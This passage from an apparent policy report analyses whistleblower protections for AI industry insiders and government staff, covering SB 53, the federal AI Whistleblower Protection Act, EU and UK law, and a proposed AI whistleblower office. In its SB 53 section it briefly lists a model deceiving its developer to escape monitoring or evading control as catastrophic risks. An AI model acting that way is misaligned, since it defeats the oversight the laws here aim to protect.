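Journalists can act faster than an agency and don't need to show that anyone broke the law. Press coverage led OpenAI to withdraw its exit terms before the SEC complaint. But journalists can't compel a company to hand over documents, and the company can respond by searching for the source instead of fixing the problem.

The source's safety also depends on how carefully the journalists work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* describes how *New York Times* reporters protected the identity of Thomas Tamm, a government lawyer who told them about secret surveillance. Reality Winner's anonymity lasted only briefly after she sent a classified document to *The Intercept*. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous technical detail once a newspaper has published it, so the press is a poor first choice for a report that contains one.

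An outside safety organisation may understand a technical warning better than any of these recipients, but it can't fine a company or order it to stop. It may also depend on the company for access to models, which gives it a reason to avoid a public dispute. Such organisations are probably most useful before an insider makes a formal report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer might learn that a worrying result has an innocent explanation and avoid the risk of reporting it needlessly. If the experts share her concern, she can make a stronger report to someone with the power to act.

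### A whistleblower office for AI

No single recipient combines technical knowledge, legal authority and experience in protecting sources. Beri and Baker therefore recommend a central office for the AI industry that would receive tips, investigate them and reward the people who sent them. They suggest it could also cover AI chip smuggling, and that an international version could cover breaches of future agreements between countries.

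Beri and Baker's main model is the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanction that results from their tip. It recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They would pay AI whistleblowers a higher percentage, unless the sanctions were very large, because people at leading developers may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers.

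Current penalties would make the rewards small. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000 under the SEC's formula. The engineer in the earlier example needed V + W to exceed $4.8 million. If the reward were 30 per cent of the fine, the fine would have to exceed $16 million for the reward alone to be enough.

The penalty must also outweigh what the company gains by breaking the law. If an early launch is worth $500 million and the authorities punish one violation in three, a fine below $1.5 billion would leave the company better off on average. But the reward has to stay below the fine. If a $10 million fine produced a $12 million reward, an employee and her company could arrange a violation, report it and share the extra $2 million.

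Money would attract false tips as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage unless the office acts on them. Suppose the office fines 40 per cent of guilty companies and 10 per cent of innocent ones $100 million each. Obeying the law then saves a company an average of $30 million in fines. If the office became careless and fined 30 per cent of innocent companies, the saving would fall to $10 million, and breaking the law would become more attractive.

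Sorting tips carefully takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to the share of useful tips, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years and a useful tip doesn't always earn one. Beri and Baker cite critics who say only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips a year for each employee, or two to three every working day.

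Even a good first check could pass more tips than investigators have time to examine. Suppose an AI office received 1,000 tips a year, of which 50 were genuine, and its first check kept 90 per cent of the genuine tips and rejected 90 per cent of the others. Investigators would receive 45 genuine tips and 95 worthless ones. If they had time for only 70 and couldn't tell which were genuine, they would examine about 22 of the original 50 genuine tips. Hiring more investigators would then do more good than attracting more tips.

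An AI office would supervise far fewer companies than the SEC does, so it should receive a more manageable number of tips. But each tip could be harder to judge. An accountant can check a suspicious payment against bank records, while an investigator who receives an engineer's report of a dangerous model may have to predict what strangers will do with it. The office would need people who could repeat the engineer's test, and AI companies would be trying to hire the same people.

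Beri and Baker also recommend that people be able to submit tips anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and that the office help them work out whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This advice could reduce the number of weak tips and the distress of people who are unsure what they have seen. The office would need strong security, since its files would contain whistleblowers' names and possibly companies' secrets. For informants abroad, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with investigations. They also suggest witness protection for whistleblowers threatened with violence.

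They advise governments to introduce the scheme gradually. A company could use a very generous reward programme to argue against other oversight, including audits. The programme would be a poor substitute for that oversight, because an auditor can examine a company even when no employee is willing to report anything.

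## What the law protects in the United States and Europe

A law against retaliation reduces what an insider can expect to lose by reporting. For the engineer in the earlier example, a 50% chance of recovering all her losses in court would reduce her expected loss as much as halving the chance of retaliation. The law may also make her employer less willing to retaliate.

The law protects a whistleblower only if her report meets every condition in the statute. These conditions cover who makes the report, what kind of fact it discloses, and who receives it, and a mistake about any of them can leave her with no claim. Statutes differ in which contracts they void, who has to prove the reason for a dismissal, and what a successful claimant receives.

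### General law in the United States

No single US federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI describes a patchwork of laws that each cover particular workers, such as railway workers who report safety violations or staff at food companies. Where no statute applies, judges in many states let an employee sue over a dismissal that violates a clear "public policy". It is hard to predict which reports a judge will accept, so the right to sue offers little reassurance to someone who has not yet reported.

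Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which makes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important general law. It forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. She may tell a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

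*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the section at length, and two phrases in it are especially useful to safety researchers. The first protects an employee whose employer merely believes that she has disclosed something or may do so, so a company cannot lawfully dismiss her to forestall a report. The second extends the protection to her whether or not disclosing problems is part of her job. Ganz and Koch warn that where a statute lacks such wording, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a hazard was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle.

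In court, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a company would have dismissed a researcher for using an unapproved messaging app even if she had never reported anything. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard but would probably lose under the higher one.

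California also amended section 1102.5 in 2023 (LegiScan, *CA SB497*). Courts now presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Because safety researchers raise concerns all the time, the presumption could apply to almost any dismissal of a researcher and require the company to justify it.

Section 1102.5 has two large gaps. It covers only employees, although developers often use contractors to test their models for dangers, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. It also does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

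Federal securities law fills neither gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against the shareholders of a listed company. The Department of Labor first read it narrowly, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. By then, many whistleblowers had lost cases because officials read the word "employee" narrowly, and California's newer law for AI companies carries the same risk.

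The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay for retaliation, as well as the SEC rewards described earlier. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee fired for telling only her manager about investor fraud can therefore use Sarbanes-Oxley but not Dodd-Frank. SEC Rule 21F-17 bans impeding reports to the agency, and the SEC can enforce it against a restrictive contract even if the contract never stopped anyone from reporting. These rules all exist to protect investors, so they apply to a dangerous model only if the company has misled investors about it.

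### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have stricter duties. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold as of January 2026. Others have probably passed it since then with larger training runs.

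Every employee in California may report a breach of SB 53, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any law. This is valuable because SB 53 turns several voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and no frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that it has tested a model for help with biological weapons, and a marketing employee learns that it never ran the test, she can report the announcement to the authorities as a violation of state law, even though she has no role in safety.

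SB 53 protects only "covered employees" when they report a danger that breaks no law. It defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, a fatal loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI notes that a broad reading of the definition would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only a few specialists in the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading is right, and until then an engineer outside the safety team who finds a failed test cannot be sure whether the law protects her.

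The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
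- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out many dangers that an insider might reasonably want to report. A model that gave excellent instructions for bombing a stadium with conventional explosives would not qualify, however many people it put at risk. A cyberattack directed by a person would not qualify either, whatever its scale. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people in different cities over a year, the deaths would not count because they did not result from a single incident. The statute also sets no minimum probability, so an employee who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths has to guess whether a judge would call the risk "material".

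A covered employee can make this kind of report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report safety incidents to that office. An employee could easily assume that warnings should go there too, and lose the protection she would have had by writing to the attorney general.

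SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It therefore offers little protection to an employee worried about how a government agency uses a model.

### Contracts, the anonymous channel and lawsuits

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of requiring staff to get the company's consent before talking to federal authorities. Such a requirement would now be unlawful for covered employees. SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

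Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share each new report and its response with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. This lets reports get past managers who might stop them, but a company could release a model and collect three months of revenue before its directors heard about a problem.

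An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for the belief. LawAI gives the example of an employee who sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence. She has used the channel correctly, but if the company discovers her identity and punishes her, she has no claim under the new provision.

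In court, SB 53 puts the same burden of proof on the employer as the general statute does. If there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, a judge can order it to keep the employee in her job while the case continues. The judge has to consider whether dismissing her would discourage colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. A lawsuit can take years, and an employee on a work visa who loses her job may have to leave the country long before it ends.

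However, SB 53 does not repeat the 90-day presumption in section 1102.5. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a week after she reports a danger that breaks no law, she must therefore prove that the report led to her dismissal. Had she reported a violation, she would start with the presumption in her favour.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for claims. The first criticism is only partly fair, because claimants can recover legal fees and use remedies under other state laws. But California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A successful lawsuit would cost the company much more, so the deterrent depends mainly on employees being willing to sue.

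### Whether late amendments weakened SB 53

The bill's protections changed considerably before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed them and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. His newspaper, the San Francisco Public Press, obtained letters from opponents who objected strongly to the early draft. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved. A California Assembly committee recorded opposition from two industry groups. Three more wanted amendments, and Anthropic supported the bill. None of this proves that a particular company or group wrote the changes.

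The draft that LawAI analysed protected contractors, but the final law does not. The final law does, however, cover more risks, because it defines a critical risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from more than 100 in the draft. It also added duties to publish and follow a safety framework, which made more kinds of company misconduct reportable.

Dropping contractors from coverage probably matters more than lowering the threshold. Hardly anyone who sees an alarming test result can tell whether the harm would reach 60 people or 110. But a contractor knows that the law excludes her, and the company knows it too when it decides whether to end her contract.

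### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and publish more detailed frameworks. The act has no whistleblower chapter. This omission does less harm than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under that law, serious harm to one person can be enough, and the report has to go to a supervisor or a public body.

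Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but there too an insider's broadest protection comes from the general whistleblower statute. LawAI explains that that statute covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee does not have to work in safety or estimate the number of deaths. The same wording in California would have protected more people than SB 53 does, with far fewer definitions to dispute.

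### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would protect insiders throughout the United States. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R. 3460 in the House), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, with no threshold for computing power or revenue.

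They could report a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief that one of these had occurred would be enough. Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem.

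The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is the bill's weakest point. Gitau and colleagues write that no other federal whistleblower law contains it and that courts could take years to settle its meaning. An employer could point to any response, even a superficial one, and argue that the employee had no protection. The requirement has some merit when staff go to Congress, because it gives the company time to fix the fault first, but the same definition applies to internal reports. The bill could therefore fail to protect an engineer who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it, before anyone has had a chance to respond.

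A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. She would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence of another reason. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

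Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the six years that a claimant would have to file a lawsuit. This may be less generous than it looks, because she must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures that the bill borrows from an aviation law. That law allows 90 days for a complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline for one. Someone who spent a year looking for a lawyer could already have missed the 90-day deadline.

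For employees of AI companies, double back pay may also be worth less than it seems. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half is equity and a court counts only salary as pay, double back pay for a year out of work would come to $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer lost. If the court included equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, and the bill does not mention it.

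Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it in several other ways. They propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also want the bill to protect employees on visas, let judges keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case, and cover reports of violations of state AI laws. The last change matters because most rules written for frontier developers are state laws. As the bill stands, an employee who told Congress that her company had breached SB 53 would have to show that it had also broken federal law or failed to deal with a serious danger.

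The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a formal vote but that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, as Legal 500 reported. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

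### Whether Congress could displace the state laws

Congress could also weaken existing protection by preempting, or overriding, state law. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The bill most likely to preempt it is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

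Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may be able to proceed without him next year.

A federal law about frontier models would probably not preempt California's section 1102.5, which covers every industry. Employees could also rely on that section to report breaches of the new federal duties, because it already covers violations of federal law. SB 53's protection for reports of dangers that break no law is more likely to be preempted, since it applies only to frontier developers. If Congress preempted it without passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, safety staff in California would have only the protections they had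 in 2025. Under Trahan's newer version, they would probably keep SB 53's protection unless the federal law contained a stronger one.

### The European Union

EU Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum standards for whistleblower protection that each member state writes into its own law. It covers a much wider range of people than any American law, including contractors, directors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

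The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act and has applied since August 2026. The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months people could report a breach of the AI Act without a clear right to protection. Kodama and Chen explain that this right belongs only to employees whose contracts come under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can report her employer to the AI Office, but the directive will not protect her from being fired for it.

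The directive protects a person who has reasonable grounds to believe that the information she reports is true. She may go to her employer or straight to a public authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give her feedback within three months. If she later sues over harm at work, she has to show only that she made a report and was harmed. The employer must then prove that it acted for other reasons. In an American court she would first have to produce some evidence that the report led to the harm, which is often the hardest part. The directive also overrides contracts that waive her rights, and it protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

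Unlike the American laws, the directive can protect someone who goes public. She qualifies if she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can do the same if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

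Suppose an engineer in Paris learns that her company will release a model next week even though its safeguards against helping with biological weapons have failed. She could argue that the danger is imminent and speak to a newspaper without waiting three months for the AI Office. She would still need to show a breach of the AI Act, which the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks should make possible in many serious cases. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen.

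The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the directive in one respect. Developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised not to retaliate against anyone who acquires information about systemic risks from their models through work for the company and gives it to the authorities. The information need not concern a breach of law. Kodama and Chen quote the wording, which refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. The rest of the sentence suggests that the promise does not cover going to the press, though a lawyer might argue that "publishing" includes it. The code gives an individual no obvious right to sue, so its value depends on whether the European Commission, which began enforcing the rules in August 2026, takes the promise seriously.

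### The United Kingdom

A British law from 1998 protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties, or dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger doesn't involve a breach of any law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The law's definition of "worker" includes many contractors and agency staff. Any agreement that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void, and there is no cap on the compensation a tribunal can award.

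The conditions become stricter when a worker takes the information outside her employer. To report to her employer, she needs little more than a reasonable belief. To report to a regulator, she must believe that the allegation is substantially true. To tell anyone else, including a journalist, she must also act reasonably and not for personal gain. She must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions if the failure is exceptionally serious.

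On paper this is one of the most sensible designs, because it lets whistleblowers take a warning further when the people closest to the problem ignore it. But Ercole's hospitals ignored their whistleblowers under this same law.

| | California, section 1102.5 | California, SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees | Employees who handle safety risks | Current and former employees, contractors | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Employees and many contractors |
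| What they may report | Violations of any law | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Federal violations, security lapses, dangers the employer fails to address | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of duty, dangers to health or safety |
| To whom | Government, supervisors | Attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors | Regulators, police, Congress, supervisors | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Employer, regulators, sometimes others |
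| Forbidden or void terms | Policies that prevent reports | Contracts and policies that prevent reports | Waivers, compulsory arbitration | Waivers | Terms that prevent reports |
| Who must prove the motive | Employee first, with help from a 90-day presumption, then employer | Employee first, then employer | Employee first, then employer | Employer | Usually employer |
| Main remedy | Compensation, fine of up to $10,000 | Court order to keep the job, legal fees, other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Full compensation under national law | Uncapped compensation |

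### A contractor who tells an outside evaluator

Suppose a contractor who tests models for a large frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a new model fails a safety test because it often gives useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company has not released the model or made false statements about it, and its safety framework has no rule for what must happen after a failed test, so it has broken no law. The contractor describes the result to a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation, and the developer ends her contract.

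She would probably lose under section 1102.5 because she is not an employee, she has not reported a violation, and the evaluator is neither a government agency nor someone with authority inside the company. She might overcome the first obstacle by arguing that a contractor who works full-time for one company is an employee, which LawAI considers possible, but the other two would remain. SB 53 would remove only the second obstacle, because it covers dangers such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. Like section 1102.5, it protects only employees, and it does not list evaluators as recipients of protected reports.

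Her position would be better under the federal bill, which covers contractors and does not require a violation of law. The main problem would be whom she told. If she had told a supervisor first and the company had ignored her, she could then have taken the same facts to a member of Congress and had a strong claim. New York's general law would treat her similarly, because it covers contractors and dangers but expects the report to go to a supervisor or a public body.

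If she worked in Paris under a French contract, the directive would cover her as a contractor, but only if she reasonably suspected a breach of the AI Act. A failed test alone is not a breach, though a plan to release the model without fixing the problem might well be. Even then, telling a private evaluator might not be protected, because the evaluator is not a public authority and a confidential conversation with one is not obviously a public disclosure. She would be safer going to the AI Office.

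British law gives her the best chance. A disclosure about a danger to health can qualify even if no law was broken, and the statute allows disclosures to people outside the company and the government. She would have to show that she believed the information was substantially true, that she had already told the developer or had good reason not to, and that choosing the evaluator was reasonable. A tribunal might well find an expert organisation that keeps secrets a more reasonable choice than a newspaper. But the danger must also be "likely", and she could fail if the tribunal took that to mean more likely than not.

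If the evaluator's researcher passes the warning to the government, the federal bill would bar her own employer from punishing her for it. But the bill would not stop the developer from retaliating, because she does not work for the developer. The developer could, for example, demand that her organisation take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a developer's non-public model under a written agreement with the developer. They point to a law that already protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, even though these employees do not work for the government directly.

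Lawmakers could also add evaluators to the list of recipients. The main objection is that a private organisation has no legal duty to keep a developer's secrets unless it has signed an agreement, and that an employee could pass information to a friendly group or even a competitor and call it an evaluator. A narrow rule would avoid most of this risk by protecting disclosures only to assessors that the developer has engaged and that have promised confidentiality, such as the four that OpenAI signed up in November 2026. The contractor could then speak to people who understand the test, and the developer would have little reason to complain about leaked secrets.

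Until a legislature adopts such a rule, the order in which she speaks to people matters a great deal. Kodama and Chen advise insiders to consult a lawyer before reporting, and many lawyers who represent whistleblowers offer a free first conversation. A lawyer would probably tell this contractor to write to the developer about her concern and to check whether its safety framework really says nothing about failed tests. If the framework requires a response and the company releases the model without one, the release violates SB 53. An employee on the same team could then report it to the attorney general with the law's full protection, but the contractor would still have almost none.

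## Whistleblowers inside government

A federal official who sees an agency misuse an AI model gets little help from the laws on AI companies. Her main protection is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most civilian employees of the executive branch. It is worded more broadly than most private-sector statutes, but its enforcement depends largely on officials the president can dismiss.

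### The 1989 act and its amendments

In 1912 Congress guaranteed federal employees the right to give it information. In 1978 it created two bodies that still handle most whistleblower cases. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) investigates retaliation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal, rules on it. Yet surveys in 1980 and 1983 found that about 70 per cent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who blamed fear of reprisal for their silence rose from 20 to 37 per cent between the two surveys, according to figures from the 1989 debate that are cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

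The 1989 act protects a report of a violation of any law, rule or regulation. It also covers gross mismanagement or waste of public money, abuse of authority, and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The employee needs a reasonable belief, meaning that a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reach the same conclusion. She can report a violation before it happens if it is "real and immediate".

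Suppose an analyst at a benefits agency finds that a new AI model rejects many valid disability claims, and that her manager left the failed tests out of a report to the agency's head. The act probably protects her if she reports that the model breaks the agency's rules for deciding claims. It does not protect her if she argues only that the agency should have bought a different model, because that is a disagreement with a lawful policy decision.

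In 2012 Congress reversed several court decisions that had narrowed the act. One had held that an employee who confronts a wrongdoer about the misconduct has not disclosed anything, and another had excluded information that was already known. Under the amended act, the analyst keeps her protection even if she complains to the manager who hid the tests, repeats what a colleague has already reported, or acts partly out of spite. The amendments also cover reports that someone suppressed or distorted research or technical information, such as by hiding test results, if the reports meet the act's other conditions.

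### How a federal employee reports

The analyst can go to her agency's inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from within and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. She can also go to OSC, which is outside the agency. OSC can refer her allegation to the agency's head but does not investigate it itself. The head must then investigate and report back to OSC, which sends the result to the president and Congress. Finally, she can go directly to Congress, where a committee can question officials in public but has no duty to take up her case.

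Unlike California's general statute, the federal act can protect a report to a journalist, as long as the information is unclassified and no statute specifically prohibits its release. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2015 to Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from long flights. A regulation forbade the disclosure, but the Court held that only a statute could remove his protection.

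If the agency demotes the analyst, she can complain to OSC, which may ask the agency to reverse the demotion and take the case to the board if the agency refuses. She can go to the board herself once OSC closes the case or 120 days have passed. She has to show that her report contributed to the demotion, and the agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway. The board can order the agency to undo the harm and can punish the managers responsible. She can appeal the board's decision to a federal court.

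### Intelligence staff, soldiers and contractors

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and several other agencies. The president can also exempt any unit that works mainly on foreign intelligence, but only before the unit punishes the whistleblower.

Intelligence staff have a separate route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in a classified programme, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to pass the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions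 on how to do so securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress later put similar rules into statute. The directive also forbids agencies to revoke an employee's security clearance as punishment. Losing a clearance would end most intelligence careers. An employee can ask a panel of inspectors general to review a case, but the panel can only make recommendations to the agency's head. Courts rarely examine clearance decisions because of the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Navy v. Egan*.

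All of these protections cover classified reports only when they go to approved recipients. An NSA analyst who believes that a model is selecting Americans for surveillance without legal authority may take a classified document to an inspector general, but the law does not protect her if she gives it to a newspaper.

The weak point is that the complaint passes through the official it may accuse. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, allegedly kept a complaint from reaching Congress for several months, which she denies. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the case and argues that staff should be able to go straight to the committees.

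A separate statute protects members of the armed forces who report to inspectors general, members of Congress or the chain of command, but using it has become riskier. According to POGO, new Defense Department standards penalise "frivolous" complaints and no longer allow anonymous ones. A sergeant who doubts the accuracy of a targeting model must now give her name to file a complaint, and she may worry that an officer will call an honest mistake frivolous.

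Employees of federal contractors also fall outside the 1989 act, but other statutes bar their employers from punishing them for reporting much the same kinds of misconduct and danger. An engineer at a frontier developer that sells models to the government may therefore have federal protection that she would lack at a company without a contract. She is protected only if she reports to certain recipients, such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official who oversees the contract. The main contractor statute excludes work for the intelligence agencies, where the public knows least about how the government uses AI.

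### How independent the oversight bodies are

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful because he had not given Congress the notice and reasons required by law. But she did not reinstate anyone, since he could have given notice and dismissed them again. The law therefore delays the removal of an inspector general without preventing it.

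The following month Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger. Two cabinet members then ran OSC in turn, first the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, whose department generates more complaints to OSC about unlawful personnel practices than any other. OSC has had a permanent head since August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Press Releases*.

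Trump also removed Cathy Harris, the only Democrat on the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reports that the Court let her removal stand while she challenged it. The Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 made her case harder to win. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law allowed a president to remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority held that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf, reasoning that voters could not otherwise hold him responsible for what his subordinates do.

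The Court did not rule on the Merit Systems Protection Board and left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary. Harris could argue that the board resembles such a court because it mainly decides disputes. The board's *MSPB FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which its acting chairman signed two weeks before the ruling, still calls it an "independent, quasi-judicial agency". Brian Hayes, an employment lawyer quoted by HR Dive, thinks challenges like hers will probably fail.

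The majority's argument about accountability works badly for whistleblowing, because voters can punish a president only for misconduct they hear about, and they may never hear about it if he can dismiss the officials who receive the reports. The argument is still serious, since an investigator who answers to nobody can also abuse her power.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation in the 2025 financial year, according to an analysis that POGO cites. Many of the rest may have been weak or outside its remit, but if even one in ten disclosures deserved an investigation, OSC referred only about a tenth of those (27 ÷ 254 ≈ 0.11). It has also cut its target from 60 referrals in 2024 to 20 in 2026. Limited funding is probably part of the reason. OSC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $31.585 million, the same amount it has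 received for three years, while *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025), from PEER, a group that represents public employees, describes a surge in disclosures.

OSC still operates, however, and some of its findings embarrass the administration. In June 2026 it told the president and Congress that the Department of Education had confirmed a whistleblower's allegation that the department had violated a federal injunction. Other cases that year concerned opioid prescriptions at a veterans' hospital and breaches of the Clean Air Act at an army depot. An official with a strong, unclassified case can succeed, but the odds look poor.

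### Officials who have lost access to OSC

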